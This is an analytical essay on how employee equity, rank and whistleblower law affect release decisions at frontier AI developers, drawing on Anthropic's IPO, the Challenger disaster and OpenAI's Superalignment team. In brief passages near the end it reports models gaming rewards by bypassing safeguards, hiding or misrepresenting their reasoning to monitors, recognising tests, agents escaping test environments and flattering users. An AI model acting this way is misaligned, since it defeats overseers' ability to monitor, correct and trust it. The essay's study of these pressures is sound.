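At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had granted 1.03 billion restricted stock units, and options on another 1.77 billion shares remained unexercised. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026). Subtracting the cost of exercising the options lowers the average to about $43 million. That figure is before tax and excludes any shares that staff already owned outright. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the total value passed $270 billion, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*.

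Most employees have much less than the average. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million, as many as 2,800 held more than $10 million and 5,100 held more than $1 million. By that estimate, a typical employee would have around $10 million. Another firm, Sacra, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million before tax. Sacra counted only vested equity and assumed a lower company value, which probably explains much of the difference. Both firms used models because Anthropic's filing does not give each employee's holdings.

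How much money staff have at stake depends more on how early they joined than on their rank. IBTimes Australia reported that options granted through 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents. An engineer who joined in 2022 may therefore have more money at stake in a release than the senior manager who has to approve it but arrived in 2026.

Much of this wealth still depends on employees staying. At the end of September, $73 billion of the $119 billion in paper gains on options had vested. The restricted stock units had not met their service condition by the day of the listing. About three fifths of the combined value of the options and stock units had yet to vest, by a rough calculation at the offer price. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few employees had left and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO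 Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Staff may also have stayed because they liked the work.

Most newly listed companies bar insiders from selling their shares for several months, a period called a lock-up. Anthropic allowed staff other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and will allow them to sell up to another 35% after it publishes its results for 2026. Its co-founders generally have to wait up to a year, though they can transfer up to 29% after about six months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

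After the first two opportunities, most employees can sell shares only through a trading plan in which they set the number, price and date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

These plans prevent an engineer who hears about a delay from selling her shares the next day, but they leave her exposed to any loss the delay causes. They may still improve discussion inside the company. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, thought the plans could make it easier for executives to share sensitive information with staff. Engineers can judge a launch better if they know what the company expects from it.

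### What a delay costs one engineer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer holds $4 million in shares of a company worth $100 billion. A three-month delay would lower the company's value by 5%. She would lose $200,000, and shareholders as a whole would lose $5 billion. The delay would also reduce the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point, and the accident would cause the public $1 trillion of damage.

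The delay is worth 1% of $1 trillion to the public, or $10 billion, twice what it costs the shareholders. But the engineer, as one of about eight billion people, receives little more than a dollar of that benefit. If the accident would bankrupt the company, the delay also protects 1% of her $4 million in shares, or $40,000, but that is still much less than the $200,000 it costs her. Considering only her shares, she should favour the delay if it reduces the chance of bankruptcy by more than 5 percentage points.

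The calculation changes if the accident could kill her. American regulators value preventing a death at around $13 million. At that rate, a 1-percentage-point reduction in her own risk of dying is worth $130,000, which together with the $40,000 nearly covers the cost of the delay. If she also cares about her family's safety, she has a clear personal reason to wait. Shares are therefore most likely to distort judgement about harms to other people, such as fraud or a cyberattack on a distant hospital. They are less likely to distort the judgement of someone who believes AI could kill everyone.

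Her incentives also change over time. Companies often pay in stages, but the simplest case is a single grant that vests all at once:

| Her position | What the delay costs her | What resigning or dismissal costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing vested | $200,000 if she stays | $4 million |
| Everything vested, nothing sold | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Everything sold | Nothing | Nothing |

Before her shares vest, an employee could lose 20 times as much money by angering a manager as she would from a late release. After they vest, she can resign without losing her shares, but a late release still costs her money. Selling the shares removes both risks, but companies often grant new ones each year, so staff who stay are rarely free of both.

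She would lose the $200,000 if she sold while the price was down. If the shares recover after the release and she can wait, she may lose little. But someone whose trading plan already schedules a sale in those three months would take the loss, or miss the sale if the price was below a minimum set in the plan.

She may not notice a loss of 5% in any case. Anthropic's shares fell 13% between the first trade and the close on listing day, so someone whose shares were worth $4 million at the first trade lost more than $500,000 in a few hours. The next morning they fell as much as 10% before the market opened, as investors worried about insiders selling, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. With swings this large, an engineer who never calculates the cost of a delay may hardly think about that cost, though an executive who has promised investors a date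 is more likely to have the figure in mind.

The incentive isn't always harmful. If the accident in the example would cost the public only $100 billion, reducing its chance by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion, which is less than the shareholders would lose. The better decision would then also be in the engineer's financial interest.

### Silence for fear of loss

An engineer may judge soundly that a model is dangerous but say nothing to her colleagues because she could lose her job and her unvested shares.

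The clearest evidence that a developer used shares to discourage criticism comes from OpenAI. Kelsey Piper's May 2024 Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity.

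Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned that April after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later put their value at about $1.7 million.

Altman replied on X the day after Piper's article that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Four days later Piper published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or exclude them from share sales. His signature doesn't prove he had noticed the clause, but the power was part of the company's formal structure. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released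 most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his shares.

This episode qualifies the table above, because vested shares make it safe to leave only if the company cannot take them back or prevent their sale. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed the exit agreement and then withheld a safety concern, partly because the agreement forbade them to mention it. Some may have had no complaint. The agreement affected people after they left, whereas current staff mainly fear losing what they have yet to earn.

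An October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, suggests that this fear is widespread. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had stayed silent in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. Asked why, 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting, and 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them.

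The 82% figure is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest, and at most justifies running a better survey. The concerns could be about safety, capability or accuracy, so a worker who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than technical staff at frontier developers. Before using the figure, a reader would need to check how many people answered, how the agency found them and where they worked. The marketing agency also has a commercial interest in a striking result.

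Some staff speak out, though often anonymously. After Anthropic's listing, employees told Axios that they feared leaders would put profits before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The employees may have stayed anonymous because they feared losing shares, but people also withhold their names because they have promised to keep company information confidential.

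### Sincere belief shaped by interest

Owning shares in the company may also affect what an engineer believes. If a test result is ambiguous, she may find the harmless explanation more convincing and honestly tell her colleagues so. A confidential hotline would not help in that case, because she would not believe she had anything to report.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes experiments they ran with colleagues on this kind of self-serving judgement. The experiments used a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair of students, one was randomly assigned to play the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both received the same 27 pages of evidence, then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 of real money, and delay cost both sides.

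Before bargaining, each student privately estimated what a real judge, given the same evidence, had awarded. Students earned an extra dollar if they came within $5,000 of the award. Each also stated what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. In the first experiment, students playing the motorcyclist put the judge's award about $14,500 higher, on average, than those playing the driver, and a fair settlement about $17,700 higher. Their role seems to have changed what they believed, since they had no reason to exaggerate when their opponents would not see the answers and a wrong estimate could cost them money.

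A second experiment, with 94 pairs, tested at what point this happened. Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence. The other half learned them only after reading it and writing down their estimates. For the third experiment in the table below, some students were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case before they bargained.

| When students learned their roles, or what they did | Gap between the two sides' estimates of the award | Pairs that failed to settle |
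|---|---|---|
| Learned roles before reading | About $18,600 | 28% |
| Learned roles after reading | About $6,900 | 6% |
| Did not list weaknesses (third experiment) | About $21,800 | 35% |
| Listed weaknesses (third experiment) | About $4,700 | 4% |

The second experiment suggests that much of the bias comes from how people read evidence when they already know which conclusion would benefit them. Employees with shares are in that position whenever they read a test result. In another version, the researchers warned students about the bias beforehand, but this did not reduce it. The students expected their opponents to be biased but did not correct for their own bias. An engineer who has thought carefully about her conflict of interest may therefore still be biased by it.

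These were students arguing over a few dollars, and an engineer with millions at stake may behave differently. She might be more biased because she has more to lose, or more careful because a mistake could hurt people and end her career. Babcock and Loewenstein also found signs of the same bias among professionals. When presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania listed districts comparable to their own, the union presidents chose districts with higher salaries than the board presidents did. But technical staff, unlike the students and both groups of presidents, have no assigned side to argue for, and many took the job partly to find dangers.

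The finding about listing weaknesses may be the most useful one for AI developers. Before a launch meeting, a company could ask those who favour release and those who favour delay to write down the best reasons for the other choice. This takes little effort, though nobody has tested it on release decisions at a frontier developer. The company could also ask reviewers without shares to interpret the test results before they hear what the product team hopes to do.

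Anthropic already applies some of this thinking to choosing its board, since trustees with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. But the technical staff whose evidence reaches those directors generally own shares.

### Wealth that is already secure

People who doubt that pay distorts judgement point out that wealth also makes people independent. An engineer with $10 million in vested shares can risk her job by objecting to a launch because she would never need another one. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably vested their stock. That may have made it easier for them to leave.

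How much this helps depends on whether people respond to the amount they could lose or to what the money would do for them. An employee with $40 million in shares would lose $2 million in a 5% fall, ten times as much as the engineer in the example, but the loss would hardly change how she lived. If money matters to her mainly as security, Anthropic's listing made her more independent. If she compares herself with richer colleagues, or has promised the money elsewhere, it may have made her more cautious about objecting.

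Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of what his family owned, which shows that people can act against a strong financial interest. Many signatories of the July 2026 letter presumably held shares too, though a slowdown across all developers would cost them less than a delay at their own company alone. These examples can't show whether shares influence the average employee, because people who kept quiet or changed their minds rarely become known.

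Dario Amodei made a similar argument about the whole company on the day of the listing. He said that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026). Having more cash makes it easier for a company to survive a delay, but shareholders still lose just as much from it.

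Some staff have also promised part of their shares to charity. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each holds between 230 and 250 million shares, so the 20% they would keep is worth about $4 billion each at the offer price. A 5% fall in the share price would still cost each of them about $200 million.

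According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, Anthropic matches charitable pledges three to one for employees hired before 17 May 2024, who can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and one to one for later hires, who can pledge up to a quarter. If the engineer with $4 million in vested shares was hired before that date and pledged half, and the company paid its match in shares, she would keep $2 million and her chosen charity would receive $8 million, including $6 million from Anthropic. If a delay then lowered the share price by 5% before the charity sold, she would lose $100,000, half as much as without the pledge, but the charity would lose $400,000.

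The pledge reduces her incentive to release early if she cares only about her own wealth, but if she cares as much about the charity's work, her total stake in the share price rises from $4 million to $10 million. A generous person could then feel more pressure to protect the price than a selfish one, and would find it easier to justify. This effect ends once the charity sells the shares.

Anthropic gives employees special shares with votes on limited matters, and thezvi reads the prospectus as allotting these shares almost entirely in proportion to what each employee has pledged to charity. On that reading, staff who have given up some of their wealth get more votes, though their charities may still benefit from a higher share price.

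### Comparing staff with different stakes

A company could test for both mechanisms with one exercise. Before a release, an outside researcher would give technical staff the same test results and ask them in a secret ballot how likely the model is to cause serious harm. The researcher would then compare their answers with what the same people say at the launch meeting.

If staff report more worry in the secret ballot than in the meeting, some are keeping quiet in the meeting. If the difference is largest among those with the most unvested equity, fear of losing it is a likely reason. If people with larger holdings also report less worry in the ballot, their shares may be affecting what they believe. Later events would show whether they were too optimistic or the others too pessimistic.

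Staff with large holdings also joined earlier than their colleagues and may trust the company more, so a fairer comparison would follow the same people as their shares vest and as they sell them. The researcher could also compare staff hired shortly before and after Anthropic's cut-off date of 17 May 2024, who probably do similar work but have very different pledge terms. If the two groups answer differently, the charity match may be affecting their judgement.

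Only the company knows what shares each employee owns, and few employees would want their manager to see answers that could be traced to them. An outside body would need to get the shareholding records from the company and the answers directly from staff, match them, and publish only the totals.

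## Whether managers judge risk differently from engineers

Executives answer for launch dates, budgets and customers, while their engineers mostly answer for whether the model works. The two groups might disagree about what is safe enough even if they owned the same number of shares. People who think managers accept more risk than engineers often cite the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

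Rank could affect someone's judgement in two ways. A manager might think an accident less likely than an engineer does. Or both might put the chance at 1%, but only the manager would accept that risk.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to failed seals in the right-hand booster.

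Engineers had found heat damage to O-rings after earlier flights. In 1982 NASA had classified the joint that the O-rings sealed as a part with no reliable backup, and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the damage. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived the constraint for six launches in a row.

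On 27 January forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and after that flight engineers had found jet-black grease where hot gas had blown past the first ring. That evening 34 people at three sites joined a conference call. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring was slow to seal, within a fraction of a second the joint might open too far for the second ring to work.

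Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, still recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights.

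Thiokol's staff left the call for what was supposed to be five minutes and talked for half an hour. Boisjoly showed his managers photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for them again. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

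Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have proved that, because even on the fatal flight five of the six joints of that type held. The engineers could at most have shown that cold made failure more likely, and they had some evidence for this that they didn't use. The commission later compared all the earlier flights and found heat damage after each of the four coldest but only three of the warmer ones. Neither the engineers nor the managers made that comparison during the call.

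The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer". But people's views that night did not depend only on rank. Lund was an executive when he recommended against launching. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project, kept urging NASA officials to delay. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought NASA should not launch if Thiokol kept recommending against it, and wanted a more senior official to know about the dispute.

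That official never heard about it, and neither did the launch director, who testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. It would have been hard for him to testify otherwise after the accident. But if he was right, the decision depended on which managers had the information as well as on how managers think.

### Feynman's estimates

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared estimates of the risk that a shuttle flight would end in disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that they ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the very low ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

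Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. At the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was about 0.025%. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it fits the engineers' estimate far better. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

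Feynman also had records of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 of which had failed. He thought carefully selecting and inspecting parts might reduce the risk to slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no crew, and that on a crewed mission the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

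The estimates for the shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines show a more complicated pattern:

| Who gave the estimate | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Managers again gave the lowest estimate of risk. But the two groups of engineers gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 33, while those of Rocketdyne's engineers and NASA's managers differed by a factor of only 10. The engineers' employers therefore seem to have influenced their estimates too. Some of Feynman's interviews were informal, and he does not say how many people gave each estimate.

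Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' optimism. They might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure funding, or they might have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they and their engineers were hardly communicating. The worst O-ring erosion had gone a third of the way to the point of failure, and Feynman rejected the argument that this gave a safety factor of three. He wrote that if an ordinary load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the crack means the design has failed.

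Feynman was much more impressed by the way NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and staff investigated every error the group found. NASA could evidently keep its standards high within its budgets and schedules. But he noted that managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because they were expensive and seemed unnecessary so late in the programme.

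### Vaughan's rival account

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident was a mistake. She had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to draw on, along with 160 interviews by government investigators. She recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she originally chose the case as an example of misconduct, because she also suspected that managers had broken safety rules to stay on schedule.

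Much of what looked like rule-breaking followed NASA's rules. Vaughan found that a waiver at NASA was a signed record that engineers had carried out an extra review and justified an exception, but members of the commission thought Mulloy had simply ignored the launch constraint when he waived it. Engineers also used the words "acceptable risk" about other parts of the shuttle, but the commission was shocked to find them in the booster documents. Even "catastrophe", which Boisjoly had used in a 1985 memo, was an official category that covered more than 700 parts, so it alarmed his managers less than it alarmed the commission.

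Engineers had written the risk assessments themselves, and those who opposed the Challenger launch had previously agreed that the O-rings were an acceptable risk. Vaughan found that, flight after flight, engineers discovered unexpected damage and treated it as a possible danger. They then analysed it, decided how much damage the joint could tolerate, and cleared the shuttle to fly. When it returned safely, they had a precedent for accepting similar damage, and later for accepting more.

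She called this the normalization of deviance. A group gradually comes to see departures from its original expectations as normal because earlier ones did no harm. No one has to decide to take a large risk, because each step looks reasonable compared with the last.

Production pressure helped keep this going. Engineers and managers both saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of engineering. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences. Uncertainties were also lost as information moved up the hierarchy. Engineers might argue about a risk all day, but by the final review their work had been cut to two pages and ten minutes.

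The commission's choice of witnesses may have made managers and engineers look more divided than they were. Of the 15 working engineers on the call, only the seven who opposed the launch testified in public. Boisjoly told the commission that nobody in the room in Utah had spoken in favour of launching. He and Vaughan could both be right if the engineers who favoured launching were at other sites or said nothing.

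When Vaughan sent a draft to the people she had interviewed, Boisjoly complained, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint was fair, since he and Thompson worked in the same culture as everyone else and still objected. Vaughan's account is strongest on the years when engineers and managers approved flights together. A customer's displeasure and the demand for proof more easily explain why Lund changed his mind within half an hour.

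Feynman and Vaughan disagree less than they seem to. He mainly compared estimates of how likely a disaster was, while she studied how people came to consider a risk acceptable. An engineer could put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and still approve the flight. Feynman, too, noticed that NASA's launch criteria grew less strict over time.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that lessons from the Challenger disaster apply to organisations that build AI. They reject the idea that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety. They expect people in information technology to recognise permanent rush work and cultures of "no bad news", in which staff learn not to report problems. Their argument is a reason to look for these conditions at frontier AI developers, but it doesn't show how common they are there.

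OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran alignment research. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but reportedly never delivered it. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three.

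Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within a day. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. In a longer post the next day, Altman and Greg Brockman defended the company's record and wrote that there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI. They promised rigorous testing and further safety research. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, and Leike joined Anthropic.

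The episode fits the view that executives give safety less weight than the people working on it, but it was partly a dispute among managers, since Leike managed a team and Sutskever had one of the most senior jobs in the company. Leike's job may also have influenced him, since most team leaders want more computing power. He was objecting to the company's priorities, which doesn't show whether he and Altman would have given different odds of a disaster.

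Vaughan's explanation could apply even if managers and engineers agreed on the odds. A product team that lacks chips has unhappy customers this week, while the harm from an alignment team lacking them may not be visible for years. Managers could turn down each request for sensible reasons, as the booster manager did when he worked on parachutes, without ever deciding to abandon the promise. Outsiders would need OpenAI's record of who asked for chips, who refused and why to distinguish this from a deliberate choice, and the company has not published one.

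### The November 2026 report and the evidence against it

Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Several employees of frontier AI companies felt that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks.

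Her sources also worried that models trained by trial and reward were getting better at cheating to raise their scores, including by bypassing safeguards. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all.

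Mills names none of her sources and supplies no test records, so readers cannot check how often the models behaved this way, or whether executives had seen the same results as the staff who criticised them. She does not give the sources' ranks, so some may be managers. Daily Sabah repeated the claims without independently confirming them.

The sources also disagreed with one another. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An executive who shared the first group's view could seem out of touch to the second. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and pointed out that it had delayed pre-training to improve security.

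Executives also warn about the dangers in public. Altman called Pachocki's proposed limit on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Amodei has called for a slower pace. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 said their leaders raised the risks openly. This is nearly the opposite of what Feynman found at NASA, where managers claimed the shuttle was far safer than their engineers thought.

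But an executive gives up much less by warning about the industry than by delaying a model, and the warning may help win support for regulation. An executive can also believe that AI is very dangerous and still expect a particular release to be safe. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is better evidence of how managers judge risk, because it held up a product. Saachi Jain, who explained the decision, was a manager.

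The available evidence doesn't show that managers at AI developers generally think accidents are less likely than engineers do. It is more consistent with a difference in how much risk people will accept, but safety staff and product engineers may differ on that as much as executives and engineers do.

There is some evidence that staff at AI developers have grown used to warning signs. One example is Coxon's remark that models routinely recognise tests. If staff once found this alarming and now plan around it, both engineers and managers may be normalising it.

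OpenAI stopped work after its agents broke out of their test environments, whereas NASA kept flying the shuttle despite O-ring damage. Resuming work after a repair isn't in itself normalization of deviance, but it would become so if staff accepted more frequent or more serious escapes each time because earlier ones had caused little harm.

### Where the comparison with spaceflight fails

On 27 January, Thiokol first suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon of the next day, when it would be warmer. The engineers knew roughly what they were waiting for, and a short delay would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle. Staff who distrust an AI model may not know what would make it safe or how long that would take, so a manager who refuses an open-ended delay isn't necessarily as reckless as one who refuses to wait for warmer weather.

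An unreleased model can do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed, whereas a shuttle on the launch pad endangers few people. Executives who delay a model's release may therefore look more cautious than they are. However, a company can sometimes release a model to a few users and withdraw it if something goes wrong, while NASA couldn't recall a shuttle after launch.

Another difference is that Feynman could compare the managers' figure with thousands of rocket flights, whereas nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes.

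AI executives often have technical backgrounds, but so did NASA's managers. "We are all engineers by training," one manager told Vaughan. Technical knowledge did not prevent the mistake, and shared training may have made it easier for managers and engineers to accept the same reasoning.

To find out whether rank matters at AI developers, an outside researcher could give engineers and managers the same full test results and privately ask each of them two questions: how likely is this model to cause a specified harm, and what is the highest likelihood at which you would release it? The possible patterns would point to different explanations:

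| What the researcher finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Managers give lower odds of harm | Rank affects how people read the evidence |
| Both give similar odds, but managers would accept more risk | Rank affects what people will tolerate |
| Managers give lower odds only when they see a summary instead of the full results | Doubts are getting lost on the way up |
| Both accept more risk with each release, without better safeguards | The whole group is normalizing the danger |

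People who like taking risks may be more likely to become managers, so the researcher would also need to question the same people before and after promotion.

Private answers would not show how a group's standards had changed over the years. To learn that, a researcher would have to do what Vaughan did and follow one recurring problem, such as models that evade monitoring, through every release decision. The researcher would need the original test results, the limits staff set at the time, the reasons they gave for changing them, and interviews with people who favoured each launch and people who objected. Vaughan could do this because a presidential commission could demand NASA's documents and later deposited them in a public archive.

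## Whether objecting changes what is released

Thiokol's engineers told their managers that Challenger was not safe to launch, and NASA launched it the next morning. Technical staff at AI developers may also be overruled when they object to a model. Some think they still do more good by staying and objecting. Others think that only leaving will make anyone listen, or that they should not help build something dangerous, whether or not anyone listens.

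Someone who stays sees the test results, attends launch meetings and can object again next time, while someone who leaves can speak more freely and no longer contributes to the work. Suppose an engineer could stay for ten more releases. If she stays, her objections have a chance *p* of changing each one. If she resigns, she has a 10% chance of changing the next release and no influence after that. She can expect to change 10 × *p* releases by staying and 0.1 by leaving, so staying changes more releases on average when *p* is above 1%. In weighing the case for staying, she should count only the changes that her replacement would not have won, and subtract any harm her own work does in the meantime.

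Nobody knows *p*, and it may depend on how she objects. The table lists the main ways to object, roughly from least to most personal sacrifice, and the main US legal protection for each. SB 53 is California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

| Way of objecting | Main protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a manager | SB 53 | Covers certain staff and certain dangers |
| Reporting anonymously | SB 53 and company policy | Colleagues may guess who it was |
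| Refusing a task | State employment law | In California, only if the task would break the law |
| Signing a collective letter | Federal labour law | Excludes supervisors, and may not cover risks to the public |
| Telling a regulator | SB 53 and securities law | The report must fit the terms of one of these laws |
| Resigning and speaking out | The terms of the exit agreement | Confidentiality duties continue |

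### What California's law protects

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that no law or contract forbids. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain staff for certain disclosures. It also bans contracts and company rules that would prevent those disclosures.

The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits this protection to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Evaluation staff clearly qualify, but a pre-training engineer who notices something alarming may not. Contractors don't qualify because legislators removed them from the bill before passing it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Outsiders whom a company hires to attack its models may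 therefore have no protection under this law.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out unsupervised, or a model escaping control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but does not need proof.

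Many real concerns fall outside that definition. A tester who warned that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered its users would probably have had no protection on this ground, because flattery is not one of the listed dangers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the decision. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way her colleagues may have become more cautious about objecting.

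Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company skips a test that its framework requires, an evaluator can report the omission without showing that anyone would die. An older section of the state's Labor Code protects other employees who report violations of the law, so an engineer with no safety duties could probably report the same omission.

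The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 does not protect statements to journalists or on social media.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This would help someone whose employer gives another reason for dismissing her. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay her legal fees if she wins.

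The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 protect an employee's job but do not delay a model's release. The state can seek a fine for a violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a launch, so a company can release the model on schedule even if an employee's report leads to a fine.

### Protection under other laws

New York's general whistleblower law is broader in some ways. It protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. It also protects those who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act covers Google DeepMind's London staff when they disclose that someone's health or safety is in danger. It can protect disclosures to the press, but under stricter conditions than disclosures to the employer or a regulator.

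No American federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its staff gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A researcher may be able to use the act if they think the company has misled investors about its safeguards, but not if they think it has described weak safeguards honestly.

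Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors and give them six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far but want Congress to go further. They stress that it would protect someone who reports a substantial and specific danger, with no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

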